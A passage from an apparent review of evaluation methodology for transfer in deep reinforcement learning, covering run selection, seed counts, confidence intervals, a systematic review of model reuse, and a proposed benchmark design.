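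| Invented agent | True mean | Standard deviation | Expected average of best 3 | Transfer score, all runs | Transfer score, best 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 100 | 20 | 132 | 100% | 100% |
| Pre-trained, no better but more variable | 100 | 40 | 163 | 100% | 124% |
| Pre-trained, worse and more variable | 90 | 40 | 153 | 90% | 116% |
| Pre-trained, better and steadier | 120 | 10 | 136 | 120% | 103% |

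Selecting runs can make harmful pre-training look helpful, and it can also hide a real gain. Nobody can tell which of these happened in Rusu and colleagues' 2016 experiments from the published averages. They gave every architecture 25 runs, which meets the minimum standard of equal tuning. But the progressive networks had one extra setting to vary, the starting value of the scalar on the old features, which may have made their results more variable.

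Unequal tuning also biases the comparison toward PathNet. If the methods were equally good and scores were normally distributed, the best of PathNet's 243 runs would be expected to score about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the best of a control's 45. With a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, PathNet would appear about 8% better, which is around half of its average lead over fine-tuning.

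Selection can also happen when researchers plot their results. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), a study of transfer between tasks, shows some measures only for runs that converged on both the source and the target task. This is reasonable for measuring how fast successful agents adapt, but it would be misleading as a measure of transfer overall, because pre-training could leave 4 runs in 10 unable to learn and still look faster among the other 6. The study also found that many of the best agents on the target task had done poorly on the source task, so the researchers designed a score that covers both.

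### Too few runs

Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. *CRAX* trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured how the uncertainty shrank with more seeds. The 95% interval around the average score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

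The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision. With the usual thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of runs per agent is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training with reinforcement learning, calculates that a gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per agent and a gain of 2 points needs 99. For transfer, if σ is 20% of the from-scratch score, detecting a 10% gain takes about 64 runs of each agent. A doubling would show up in two or three. The largest gains from transfer are therefore fairly safe from this problem, but many differences between one transfer method and another are not.

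A comparison based on few runs can miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5% of DQN agents fail badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failures, in which case the average is too high and seems more certain than it is.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and compared the results with published ones, most of which used 3 to 10 runs. When they compared an algorithm with itself by median score, differences of 20% could appear even with 100 runs. They also found that several published improvements on other benchmarks had only a 50% to 70% chance of being improvements on a randomly chosen task.

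"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting an interval instead of a single number. The interval comes from drawing runs at random, with replacement, from the runs on each task, recomputing the overall score, and repeating this thousands of times. It spans the middle 95% of the resulting scores. The paper also recommends showing what share of runs exceeds each score, and summarising results by the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs.

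The interquartile mean can hide failures caused by pre-training. If pre-training makes a fifth of runs fail completely, most of those runs fall in the discarded bottom quarter. Patterson and colleagues raise the same objection about DQN's rare failures. They advise choosing settings with one set of seeds and measuring performance with new ones. They also suggest comparing agents in pairs that share a seed, which removes some of the noise.

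Later work suggests that more runs are needed. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks, so they knew the true averages. When every task counted equally, the 95% intervals were reliable only with about 50 to 100 runs per algorithm and task, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had found 10 runs adequate on Atari. Part of the difference may come from the correction Jordan and colleagues made for comparing many algorithms and tasks at once, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends. Such a correction matters for tables of source and target pairs, because if pre-training did nothing on any of PathNet's 36 Atari pairs, about two would still pass a 5% test by chance.

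### A systematic review

*Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Patil and Ghofrani, 2026) reviews 15 studies that reuse trained models in deep reinforcement learning, 12 of them on transfer or distillation (training one network to copy another). The gains came mostly where the source and target tasks shared a lot of structure, or where the method controlled what it reused, for example by learning when to stop following an old policy. Most of the studies did not report their training budgets well enough for a fair comparison. They often did not count training on the source task, and few tested a single stronger agent with the same total budget.

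The review is a master's project, and one person did all the screening and coding. The search covered two engineering databases and the citations of eligible papers, and 547 of the records came from IEEE Xplore. The search terms did not include "fine-tuning" or "pre-training", which may be why progressive networks, PathNet and the Sonic experiment are missing from the review.

A bigger problem for the review's main conclusion, that shared structure causes the gains, is that all 15 studies report some benefit. The conclusion is plausible, but testing it would also require studies where transfer failed, to see whether they lacked shared structure. The review's point about training budgets is stronger because it depends only on what the papers report.

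### An experiment that would settle more

Patil and Ghofrani propose a benchmark that keeps the target tasks fixed while varying how much the source tasks overlap with them and how much pre-training costs. With the numbers from Sonic, it could compare these agents on 11 target levels:

| Agent | Steps of pre-training | Steps per target level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | none | 5.5 million |
| Pre-trained on related levels | 50 million | 1 million |
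| Pre-trained on unrelated games | 50 million | 1 million |

The agent trained from scratch provides both baselines. Its performance after the first million steps is the usual baseline, and its performance at the end is the baseline with a matching total budget. The agent pre-trained on unrelated games shows how much of any gain depends on similarity between tasks. Researchers would tune each agent with the same number of trials on separate levels, then run the chosen settings with new seeds.

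Studies should also repeat the pre-training. They often pre-train once and vary only the fine-tuning seed, as Matthews and colleagues did for Car-Ramp. Suppose pre-training and fine-tuning each contribute a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of ten fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained policy appears to have a standard error of about 6 points, but the true figure is about 21, because repeating only the fine-tuning doesn't average out the variation from pre-training. With ten separately pre-trained policies, each fine-tuned once, the standard error is about 9.

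Ten repetitions of the whole design would take about 1.8 billion steps, not counting tuning. At the speed of Kinetix on medium-sized levels, that is about 16 hours on one GPU, so computing time is no longer a good reason to skip the matched baseline in a fast simulator. For slower tasks, Jordan and colleagues recommend small controlled experiments that test why a method works. For example, when Wołczyk and colleagues moved the familiar stages of a robot task to the start of the episode, forgetting disappeared. Detecting an effect that large does not take 100 seeds.
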